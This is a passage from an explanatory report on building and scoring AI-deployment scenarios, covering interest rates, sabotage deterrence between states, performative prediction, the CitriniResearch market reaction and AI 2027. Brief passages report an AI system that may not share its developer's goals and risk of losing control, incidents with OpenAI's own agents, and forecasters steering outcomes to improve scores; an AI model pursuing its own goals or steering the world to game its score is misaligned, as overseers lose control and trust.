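where γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With invented values of 1 per cent for impatience and 1 for γ, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of about 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, gives about 31 per cent.

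In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against confident predictions of explosive growth than against predictions that give it a modest chance. Suppose, in the same simple model, that investors see a one-in-ten chance of growth jumping to 30 per cent in ten years. If it does, they will be more than a hundred times richer by the time a 30-year bond pays out, and the payment will mean almost nothing to them. So they value the bond about a tenth less. Spread over 30 years, that raises the interest rate only from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent. If they thought the chance was one in two, the rate would be about 5.4 per cent. A one-in-ten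 chance of extinction would have almost the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth, so the rate alone doesn't show which of the two investors anticipate.

Chow and colleagues support their argument with data from inflation-linked bonds and with inflation forecasts covering 89 countries, which show that long-term real interest rates are higher where people expect higher growth. No country in the data had expected growth near 30 per cent.

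Interest rates might even fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains that in this model AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, and the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds save more because they expect to consume less.

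Andrews and Farboodi's own evidence also suggests lower rates. They examined American government bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

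In a simple model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Both would be strange reactions to news that AI was coming faster. Andrews and Farboodi list explanations besides Maresca's. AI might enrich people who save a lot, or it might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

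One study found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) suggests that investors' beliefs may not have moved much overall across a broader set of releases that includes open models.

Long-term real rates in the United States have risen since 2020, by about 1 percentage point on many estimates of where they will settle. AI news does not appear to explain the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found that their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. Like Andrews and Farboodi, they used model releases as news, so their result does not independently confirm the earlier one. Three-day windows would also miss gradual changes in investors' views of AI.

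Households may not be looking ahead at all. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, quotes McKay, co-author of the counterfactual method, who doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. Americans also do not seem to be saving out of fear, since their saving rate is near historic lows. But investors' expectations of AI still affect households through share prices, because people can spend more when their pension funds grow even if they have no expectations of AI themselves. McKay estimates that stock market gains since ChatGPT's launch add between 0.5 and 1 per cent of GDP to consumption each year.

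Even outside AI, NBER's *Understanding the Macroeconomic Implications of Heterogeneity*, a research summary, describes evidence on anticipatory spending as "relatively scant".

Interest rates matter in a deployment scenario because companies borrow to build data centres. Expectations of advanced AI could slow deployment by raising rates or speed it up by lowering them. The evidence leans towards lower rates around model releases, but it isn't strong enough to leave out the case where rates rise.

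### Acting before a rival succeeds

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that fears a rival's superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will sabotage the project rather than wait to see how the rival uses it. The state will try hacking first and resort to bombing if necessary. The three think that because every government can foresee this, the threat would deter any of them from racing to build superintelligence, somewhat as nuclear weapons deter a first strike.

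The timing can be worked out with invented numbers. A government would lose 100 if its rival succeeded. Sabotage would cost it 20, mostly through the risk of war, and would stop the project half the time. If q is the probability that the rival will otherwise succeed, sabotage pays when

0.5 × q × 100 > 20,

or when q is above 40 per cent. Now suppose that the rival is moving its computers underground, so that from next year sabotage would work only one time in five. It would then be worth at most 20, which is no more than it costs. The government has to act this year or never, even though waiting would tell it more about q.

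The rival can foresee this too. It might slow down, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope, or it might dig faster and hide more, just as firms rush to beat the levy. Digging faster shortens the time in which sabotage could work, which gives the other side a reason to attack sooner. The threat could therefore lead to restraint or to the race it was meant to prevent, depending on whether the rival finds it easier to stop or to protect itself.

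Critics can also question whether governments would know when to act. An improved training method may leave no visible trace, unlike a missile site, which satellites can photograph. A government that misjudges q could start a war over a project that was going to fail. The loss of 100 is just as uncertain. A country six months behind would lose far less if it could catch up before its rival gained much from the lead.

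States have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons programme early and sometimes held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, long before Iraq could have built a weapon. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. A decade without attacks on AI projects would not show whether deterrence had worked or nobody had taken the threat seriously.

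A state or company can also pre-empt a rival by developing the technology first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as an asset whose future value becomes more uncertain as systems improve themselves. In standard investment theory, such uncertainty favors waiting, but an investor who fears losing the whole prize to a competitor has a reason to invest early.

### Choosing how far ahead actors look

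A scenario can use a fixed rule for how actors respond when a law or contract dictates the response. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays people after they lose their jobs, whatever anyone expected. A fixed rule is also good enough when nobody can act early, such as when the change comes without warning.

Adaptive actors learn from what has already happened. A common rule is

new expectation = old expectation + a × (what happened − old expectation)

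with a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and a levy of $10 arrives unannounced, a firm that expected nothing will expect $5 for the following year and, if the levy stays, $7.50 for the year after. On present evidence, this is a reasonable way to represent most households' views of AI, and probably those of small firms with nobody to follow legislation.

It makes sense to model an actor as forward-looking when the change has a public date, the actor benefits from acting early, and it employs people to anticipate such changes. Large firms facing a levy meet all three conditions. Bond investors and governments watching a rival meet the last two, but have no public date to work from. Forward-looking actors don't need perfect foresight, so the scenario should state what each one believes, such as a 60 per cent chance that the levy becomes law. If the government keeps its plans secret or changes them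 often, Lucas's argument implies that no way of modelling the actors will give a reliable answer, and it is more honest to report a wider range of outcomes than to build a more sophisticated model.

The loop gain may also need to change. Workers who expect layoffs might save more before losing any pay, which would raise the gain. Workers who trust the government to help might keep spending, which would lower it. The table shows the invented economy in the year before the levy starts, with the policy offset at 0.4 throughout.

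| Who looks ahead | Adoption | Loop gain | First-round effect (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed or adaptive firms) | 30% | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| Firms with half of the suitable work | 37.5% | 0.6 | 3.75 | 4.7 |
| All firms | 45% | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| All firms, and workers who trust the government | 45% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| All firms, and workers who fear layoffs | 45% | 0.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

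An author should report these rows separately, because their average describes an economy that none of the assumptions would produce. The results for fixed and adaptive firms diverge only once the levy begins, so the report should also include a figure for a later year. By then, the firms that rushed may have little left to hand over, and the ranking could reverse.

It also helps to name an early observation that would favour one row over another, which here is adoption in the months between the announcement and the start of the levy. If adoption stays near 30 per cent even though firms know the date and the exemption, they are probably not looking ahead or don't believe the levy will happen.

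## When publishing a scenario changes what happens

Firms hurried to beat the levy because the government had announced it. A published scenario can also change behaviour, even without a government announcement. Suppose someone publishes the version of the invented economy in which nobody helps and the loss reaches 7.5 points, and assume for simplicity that each point of lost work raises unemployment by one point. If ministers read the scenario and subsidise jobs, unemployment rises by less than 7.5 points, but it may rise by more if families read the scenario and stop spending.

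The publication effect is the change in events caused by people reading a scenario. Readers can prevent the scenario, or help bring it about by protecting themselves. The same text can have both effects, depending on who reads it and what they can do. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that forecasts are most likely to be self-fulfilling in finance, where the people watching the forecast also determine the outcome. An election forecast can be self-defeating if the favourite's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain, or if the other side works harder.

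### A published value that still comes true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. But Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, writing about elections in the same year, showed that under certain conditions a forecaster can find a prediction that will still come true after readers react to it.

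Let F be the rise in unemployment that the author publishes, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

actual rise = 7.5 − 0.5F.

For each extra point in the published forecast, the government does enough to prevent half a point of unemployment. If the forecast is 7.5 points, unemployment rises by 3.75, the same as with the policy offset of 0.4. Publishing 3.75 would also be wrong, because a less alarmed government would do less and unemployment would rise by 5.6 points. A forecast of 5 points is self-consistent, because unemployment rises by 5 points when that figure is published.

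*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the general proof. Suppose the outcome must lie between 0 and 10. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 10. If it varies continuously with the published forecast, then some forecast from 0 to 10 must equal the outcome that follows its publication.

The proof allows for more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose families ignore any forecast below 4 points, and unemployment rises by 3. If the forecast is above 6, they panic and unemployment rises by 9. For forecasts between 4 and 6, the outcome climbs steadily from 3 to 9. The self-consistent forecasts are then 3, 4.5 and 9. An author who publishes 9 will be right, but will have caused 6 points of unemployment that publishing 3 would have avoided.

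There may also be no such value if the response is abrupt. Suppose the government launches an emergency programme only if the published figure is 6 or more. Publishing any figure below 6 then leads to an outcome of 7.5, and publishing 6 or more leads to 3.75, so any figure the author publishes will be wrong. Many laws and budget rules have thresholds like this.

Continuity in individual decisions may not be enough either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

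### When repeated revisions settle

An author who doesn't know how readers will react might publish a figure, observe the outcome and publish that next time. This works in the running example, where the published figures would be 7.5, 3.75, 5.6, 4.7 and 5.2. Each revision overshoots 5 but halves the error.

The −0.5 is the loop gain of publication, the change in the outcome caused by one extra published point. The earlier formula for feedback therefore gives the self-consistent value, 7.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 5. In the table, readers react more strongly in the lower rows, and the starting point is adjusted so that 5 remains self-consistent. Unemployment can't fall below its initial level.

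| Actual rise | First edition | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5F | 7.5 | 3.75 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 10 − F | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 12.5 − 1.5F | 7.5 | 1.25 | 10.6 | 0 | 12.5 |

In the second row, alarm and complacency alternate forever. In the third, the swings grow until they hit the limits, even though a correct forecast exists. The author could still find it by revising each forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome. The third row would then run 7.5, 4.4, 5.2 and 5.0.

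All of this assumes that the economy and the readers stay the same between editions. But a job subsidy introduced after the first edition may still be running when the second appears, and readers who have seen one forecast fail may ignore the next. A scenario about the first wide deployment of AI agents may have only one edition.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem with models that are updated repeatedly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. Predictions like this are called performative because they influence what they predict. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the model on new data, which also reflect people's reactions to the previous version.

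Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if people's reactions are weak enough. Their condition is

ε × β / γ < 1

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly such a shift alters the direction in which the model needs adjusting, and γ how sharply the model's error grows as it moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining shrinks the remaining distance to the resting point by at least the factor on the left. This factor plays the same role as the size of the loop gain in the unemployment example, and if it reaches 1, retraining may never settle.

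Perdomo and colleagues call the resting point performatively stable, because retraining on the data the model has produced would return the same model. A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 adds a fifth of a point to that chance. A forecast of 75 per cent is self-consistent, because it raises the chance to 75. A forecast of 83 per cent is wrong, because it raises the chance to only 77. Yet its expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the correct forecast, because the higher forecast makes the event slightly easier to predict.

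There are therefore two ways to improve a score, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means predicting the world better as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards something easier to predict. The author of a widely read scenario can do some steering, though less than a company whose recommendations decide what millions of people watch.

Later work has relaxed the 1954 conditions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can efficiently find accurate predictions even if the response jumps, as long as they can choose partly at random and accuracy means being right on average. With the emergency programme, an author could publish 5.9 six times in ten and 6.1 the rest of the time. The average forecast and the average outcome would both be about 6, although each forecast would be well off.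 That might suit a bank making thousands of predictions, but it wouldn't help someone publishing one scenario. Perdomo also proves that predictions can pass demanding tests of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) takes an approach closer to the if-then form. In its example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. No single forecast is correct, but a pair that predicts many cases without distancing and few with it is correct. Officials can read both forecasts and choose distancing without making either one false.

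The pair of forecasts works only if it affects the outcome solely through the condition. If "many cases without distancing" frightens people into staying at home without an order, it becomes less accurate. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual ways of scoring forecasts don't in general reward correct ones in these settings, even when the forecasts are conditional. A forecaster can score better by nudging readers towards whichever condition is easier to predict, much as a trader in a decision market can profit by getting a worse policy chosen.

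Most of this research concerns models that make separate predictions about many people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms that produce models suited to the data that results from deploying them. A published scenario makes one claim about a whole economy, as in the 1954 papers, so its author usually has to guess how people will respond instead of measuring it.

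### The market after the CitriniResearch scenario

CitriniResearch published its imagined memo from 2028 on Sunday 22 February 2026. American share prices fell the next day. This is the best-known case in which publishing an AI scenario may have changed what happened, but a lot of other news arrived at the same time.

President Trump was replacing tariffs that had lost their legal basis, and Fortune (2026) reported that the proposed global rate had gone from 10 per cent to 15 and back to 10 within days. Anthropic had announced a tool on the Friday that finds security flaws in software, and on the Monday it announced that its AI could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that banks still use widely.

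Early on Monday, *Stocks sell off as traders wake up* (Edwards, 2026) attributed falling prices in Asia and Europe to the tariffs. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were down 0.22 per cent. According to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), the index then opened roughly flat and briefly rose before software shares dropped and financial shares followed.

The figures below come from Guilfoyle's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* (2026), except for the first row. That row comes from Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* and appears to describe intraday prices.

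| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | More than 8% each | Tariffs, and existing nerves about AI |
| US bank index | 4.3% | Tariffs, the COBOL announcement |
| US software index | 3.9% | Both Anthropic announcements |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | 9.9%, after 8% on Friday | The security tool |
| IBM | 13.2% | The COBOL announcement |
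| S&P 500 | 1.0% | All of the above |

Commentators disagreed about what caused the selling. DePorre (2026) called the scenario the primary reason, while City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reported that the scenario was not the only cause and pointed to the COBOL tool, tariffs and high share prices. Guilfoyle attributed a large part of the losses to Anthropic.

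The evidence for a publication effect is strongest for the delivery and payment companies. CitriniResearch had named DoorDash and described how AI agents might avoid card fees, and neither of Anthropic's tools threatens a food delivery business. Tariffs probably don't explain why DoorDash fell eight times as much as the market. By contrast, CrowdStrike's shares began falling two days before the scenario appeared, and IBM sells the mainframes on which much COBOL runs. For banks and software companies as a whole, the scenario and the other news were all reasons for shares to fall, so daily prices can't separate their effects.

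The timing doesn't show whether the scenario caused the fall either. Traders could have read it on Sunday, but prices didn't fall until after the market had opened. Later news may have caused the fall, or the scenario may have taken time to spread. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a longer delay. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and data on the model's use had circulated. The paper cautions that choosing which dates to examine is partly a judgement, and that other news came out on those dates.

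*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured unusual price movements around 24 February and found the sharpest falls among firms whose revenue depended most on the slow, costly modernisation of old systems. Investors apparently distinguished between business models, which fits a reaction to the COBOL news. But the study's main window runs from one trading day before the 24th to one after, so it also captures any reaction to the scenario on the 23rd. A better test would compare minute-by-minute price movements of companies that CitriniResearch named with those of similar companies it left out, before and after the COBOL announcement.

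On this evidence, the scenario probably caused a good part of the falls in delivery and payment shares, an unknown part of the falls in bank and software shares, and little of the fall in IBM's. It lowered the market as a whole by at most about 1 per cent that day, unless other news was pushing prices up. That figure partly reflects money moving between companies, since Guilfoyle notes that 5 of 11 funds tracking sectors of the S&P 500 rose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, found that the index was less than 2 per cent lower than a month earlier.

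A fall in share prices would help the scenario come true only if it weakened the economy. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10 per cent fall lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would reduce American growth by about 0.5 percentage points. If smaller falls have proportional effects, a lasting fall of 1 per cent would reduce growth by about 0.05 percentage points. That is far too little to start the slump described in the memo, even if the scenario caused the entire fall.

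Other readers may have reacted in ways that make the scenario less likely. According to Bloomberg, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang responded that shopping by AI agents would transform the industry and that it would need to adapt. Investors who sold risky loans early would also have less to lose later. CitriniResearch had said it hoped to leave readers better prepared. Nobody has measured these effects, and they would be harder to detect than a fall in share prices.

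### Moore's Law and *AI 2027*

Some forecasts come true because an industry adopts them as targets. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then based its planning documents on it so that chipmakers, their investors and governments could coordinate. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if its chips improved more slowly than the law predicted.

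Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI could work similarly. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talented staff, which may speed up development, and may also prompt regulation. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. This seems plausible, but the review doesn't measure any such effect. Moore's Law also gave chipmakers a specific improvement to achieve by a set date, whereas engineers can't work out what to build next from a forecast of AGI by 2030.

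*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, reached powerful readers. In May 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would keep going.

This shows that he knew of the scenario, but not that it changed his mind. Many American officials already feared losing a race with China. The interview also illustrates how a warning can backfire, since a reader of a story about a dangerous race may mainly conclude that a rival is racing. Showing that the scenario influenced policy would require something like a memo that cites it as a reason for a decision, or a record of what an official favoured before and after reading it.

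The case that *AI 2027* influenced laboratories is weaker. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed specific incidents with its own agents, although the pauses might look like the slower of the scenario's two endings. Laboratories were already trying to automate AI research before the scenario appeared, and Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, so similarities between the scenario and the companies' plans could come from the companies influencing him.

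Its influence on other forecasters is easier to document. CFG borrowed from it, and Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for feedback on their review. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. An official who finds the same dates in several reports may be reading one group's opinion several times.

### Choosing what to publish

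In the invented economy, one option for an author who expects readers to react is to publish 7.5 and label it as the path if nobody responds. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a global forecasting platform, recommends wording of this kind ("if no action is taken, then ...") so that readers don't treat a bad outcome as inevitable. Publishing this figure is honest if the author explains which responses she left out. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays out automatically, so a path with no response may be impossible.

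Labelling a scenario as "not a prediction" may not change how readers act. Newspapers repeated CitriniResearch's statement that its memo was not a prediction, but investors still seem to have sold some of the shares it named. They could have done so without misreading the memo, because a scenario can alert investors to a risk they had overlooked and give them a reasonable ground for selling. The label mainly protects the author from being wrongly accused of having predicted the slump. It doesn't help ministers judge what will happen once they have acted.

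If she drops the label and publishes 7.5 as a plain forecast, knowing that the rise will then be 3.75, she is deceiving readers for their own good. She may be tempted to do so because publishing the accurate figure, 5, would leave more people unemployed. By the same formula, publishing 10 would reduce the rise to 2.5. But the formula assumes that readers believe the forecast. Once they learn that she exaggerates, they will react less, including when she has an emergency to report.

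Publishing the self-consistent value of 5 gives budget planners a number they can use, but the author can find that value only if she correctly predicts how readers will react. If each published point prevents 0.3 points of unemployment instead of 0.5, publishing 5 leads to 6, and if it prevents 0.7 points, the result is 4. Publishing 5 alone also doesn't show that the figure depends on a government response. A minister might conclude that unemployment will rise by 5 points whatever he does, and cancel the subsidies needed to keep the rise to 5. The author should therefore publish the assumed response alongside the number. If several values are self-consistent, she should also say that she chose one of them.

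She could instead show the scenario only to the finance ministry. Grunberg and Modigliani called a prediction private only if it cannot affect events, so they would count a confidential scenario as public if the ministry acts on it. Secrecy makes sense if the text would help an attacker or start a run on a named bank. But it also means that outsiders can't find the scenario's mistakes, families can't prepare, and anyone who has seen it could trade on it. If it leaks, readers may find it more alarming because the government tried to hide it.

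Boeken and colleagues note that Covid-19 forecasters sometimes avoided the problem by looking only a short way ahead, before new health measures could affect the numbers. That isn't possible for a scenario about several years of AI deployment.

Paired branches seem the best choice for most published scenarios. The author would publish a rise of 7.5 points if the government does nothing new and 3.75 if it restores 40 per cent of missing work. Ministers can then see how much difference their decision would make, and the author doesn't have to guess what they will decide. Paired branches also solve the problem of the emergency programme, for which no single number was correct.

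Readers who aren't ministers will still want to know which branch to expect. If the author gives the government a two-in-three chance of acting, the weighted average of the branches is 5, the same as the self-consistent value. But publishing that probability may change it, for example if ministers relax because everyone expects them to act. She can leave the probability out, which makes the report somewhat less useful to businesses and families, or include it as a separate judgement, so that an error in it doesn't discredit the branches.

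Paired branches are most reliable when the condition covers every way readers could affect the outcome. Climate scientists forecast temperatures for given levels of emissions, and publishing the forecasts may change emissions but not how the atmosphere responds to them. Economic scenarios are less reliable. If families read "7.5 points" and cut their spending, unemployment could rise by more than 3.75 points even if the government does what the second branch assumes. The author could make household spending a second condition, but she would have four branches to explain instead of two.

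## Checking a scenario and scoring it afterwards

Before publishing paired branches, or a scenario in any other form, an author should look for the mistakes that critics would otherwise find.

Internal consistency comes first, because a contradiction makes the other checks pointless. Everything an event depends on has to be in place by the time it happens. Suppose the motor-insurance scenario's baseline includes a law that requires a person to approve every claim until 2032. The insurers would still need many of the handlers they are supposed to lose by the end of 2030, so the author has to reduce the job losses or explain why the law is lifted early. Terms also have to keep one meaning throughout, which "narrow" does not in CFG's description of the American lead.

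The author then asks whether any actor could do better by acting differently. If an insurer in the story keeps using agents that cost more than its staff did, the story needs a reason, such as a contract the insurer can't leave.

After that, the author looks for the assumption whose change would reverse the conclusion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offer a model simple enough to test by hand. It predicts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and the model assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. The wait is then

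doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Kokotajlo's estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one estimate at a time, using alternatives that the three also discuss.

| Change | Predicted date |
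|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |

Only the last change would reverse a conclusion that the milestone will arrive before 2029. The reversal happens at a present uplift of about 1.4, and existing estimates fall on both sides of that figure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. An author could therefore learn more by measuring present uplift better than by further debating the uplift required.

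Small changes can also combine. A present uplift of 1.6 or a doubling time of 6 months alone leaves the date in 2028, but together they move it to February 2029.

The last check is for outcomes that no branch covers. For example, the two branches for the invented economy omit the case where a government announces a levy and sets off a rush to automate. The author doesn't have to write a branch for every gap but should tell readers which gaps remain.

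### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, applies similar checks to policy proposals. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests.

The group's main reason is that abstract proposals can hide gaps. Someone who recommends retraining because it suited earlier waves of automation may not have asked where office workers would go if AI could do all office work. To write a scenario, they have to say which jobs the workers move to, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon robots could do them too. Similarly, someone who wants to "beat China" to AGI has to say what the winner would do with a lead of perhaps a year.

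The group found a gap of this kind in its own work. In a draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The group realised that each country would need a way to check the other's compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved verification up their list of policy priorities.

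That is an improvement, but it is easy to add a programme to a story. The revised version still needs an explanation of who would pay for the technology before the two governments want an agreement, and of whether the technology could be ready in time.

The group also tries the method on legal liability for AI companies. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain has a system that speeds up its research fifty-fold but may not share the company's goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain risks losing control of the system if it keeps using it, but would lose its lead by shutting it down. The group thinks liability law does little to help here, but accepts that it might matter more for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI. A supporter of liability could write a scenario about one of those dangers and see how contrived it had to be before the law made a difference.

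One reader objected to testing whether actors follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls as moves that no one would predict from a rational account of American interests. The group allows scenarios to include mistakes and failures to coordinate, but wants the writer to explain why they happen. This seems a fair answer if the writer has evidence of how a particular leader behaves. The test also can't identify a single future when several outcomes are stable, as in one version of the Alder and Birch game.

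The AI Futures Project acknowledges that stories have other drawbacks. They take longer to read than a list of principles, don't show which details matter or how confident the writer is in them, and can leave writers too attached to one future. The group treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a policy is good. Even that minimum may be too easy to meet, because the person who wants the policy also chooses the obstacles, and a critic would probably choose harder ones.

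### Why detail persuades

Lengthening the earlier six-step story to ten steps, each still 80 per cent likely, cuts its probability from 26 to 11 per cent. Each added step can only lower the probability, yet it often makes the story more convincing.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on this in 1983. In one, they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. Later experiments found that fewer people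 make the mistake when asked how many cases out of 100 would fit each description. Questions about a scenario can easily be rephrased this way.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about *AI 2027*, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a specific story can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

Defenders of detailed scenarios can add that each one stands for a family of similar paths. Suppose the ten-step story would reach the same conclusion even if any two steps went differently, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that at least eight steps happen is then 68 per cent. The exact story is still only 11 per cent likely, but few readers care whether every step happens.

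This reply works only if the author says beforehand which steps can change. Otherwise she can claim that almost any outcome belongs to the family. The steps that can't change deserve most of the checking. If there are five of them, each with a probability of 80 per cent, the whole family has a probability of at most 33 per cent.

### Running many sets of assumptions

In exploratory modelling, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1990s, an analyst runs a model with thousands of combinations of assumptions instead of relying on one story. She looks for the combinations in which a policy fails, and doesn't need to know beforehand how probable each one is.

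Suppose a policy fails if the invented economy loses more than 6 per cent of its paid work. Retraining raises the share of displaced work that employers reabsorb from 50 to 70 per cent. Job subsidies restore 40 per cent of missing work. In the third row, the government doubles the subsidies once adoption passes 45 per cent, and they then restore 80 per cent. The table's cells show the percentage points of paid work lost.

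| Policy | Adoption 30%, loop gain 0.6 | Adoption 60%, loop gain 0.6 | Adoption 30%, loop gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.5 | 9.0 (fails) | 9.0 (fails) |
| Job subsidies | 3.75 | 7.5 (fails) | 5.0 |
| Job subsidies with a trigger | 3.75 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The subsidies with a trigger pass in all three scenarios, so an author who had written only these might recommend a policy that fails in other cases. The failures appear when adoption can take any value up to 60 per cent and the loop gain any value up to 0.8. With a loop gain of 0.8, the policy fails whenever adoption is between 36 and 45 per cent. At 40 per cent, for example, the loss is 6.7 points, because adoption is too low to trigger the larger subsidy. Moving the trigger to 35 per cent removes the failures throughout the range.

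None of the three scenarios would have revealed this. But exploratory modelling covers only the assumptions the analyst varies, over the ranges she chooses. If a model leaves out credit losses, thousands of runs won't show their effect. The table also leaves out cost, and a government may be unable to afford the policy that fails least often. Writing a detailed story can help find omissions, which is how the AI Futures Project found its missing technology. An author could use a story to find factors and then vary them in a model.

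### When an if-then claim can be scored

If insurers send agents only 15 per cent of their claims, the prediction that employment will fall by a fifth when they send half is void. It counts as neither a success nor a failure, whatever happens to employment.

Arguments are most likely when the "if" nearly happens. The share might reach 48 per cent, or it might reach half while people quietly redo much of the agents' work. The author should therefore specify in advance who will measure the share, on what date, and how close counts as meeting the condition.

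In some real forecasts, it is hard to judge whether the condition has been met. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed the opposite of what their published notes implied. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Strictly speaking, that condition has already failed, because OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. By November they were assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is more practical but needs a definition of "substantial". One option is to add the length of any pause to the predicted date, and to void the forecast if pauses exceed six months.

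Even when the "if" happens, one result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast that employment will fall by a fifth scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way. A good forecaster who says 70 per cent will therefore score worse than someone who always says 50 per cent three times in ten. Telling skill from luck takes dozens of scored claims, and if each "if" has a one-in-ten chance of happening, only about ten claims in a hundred can be scored.

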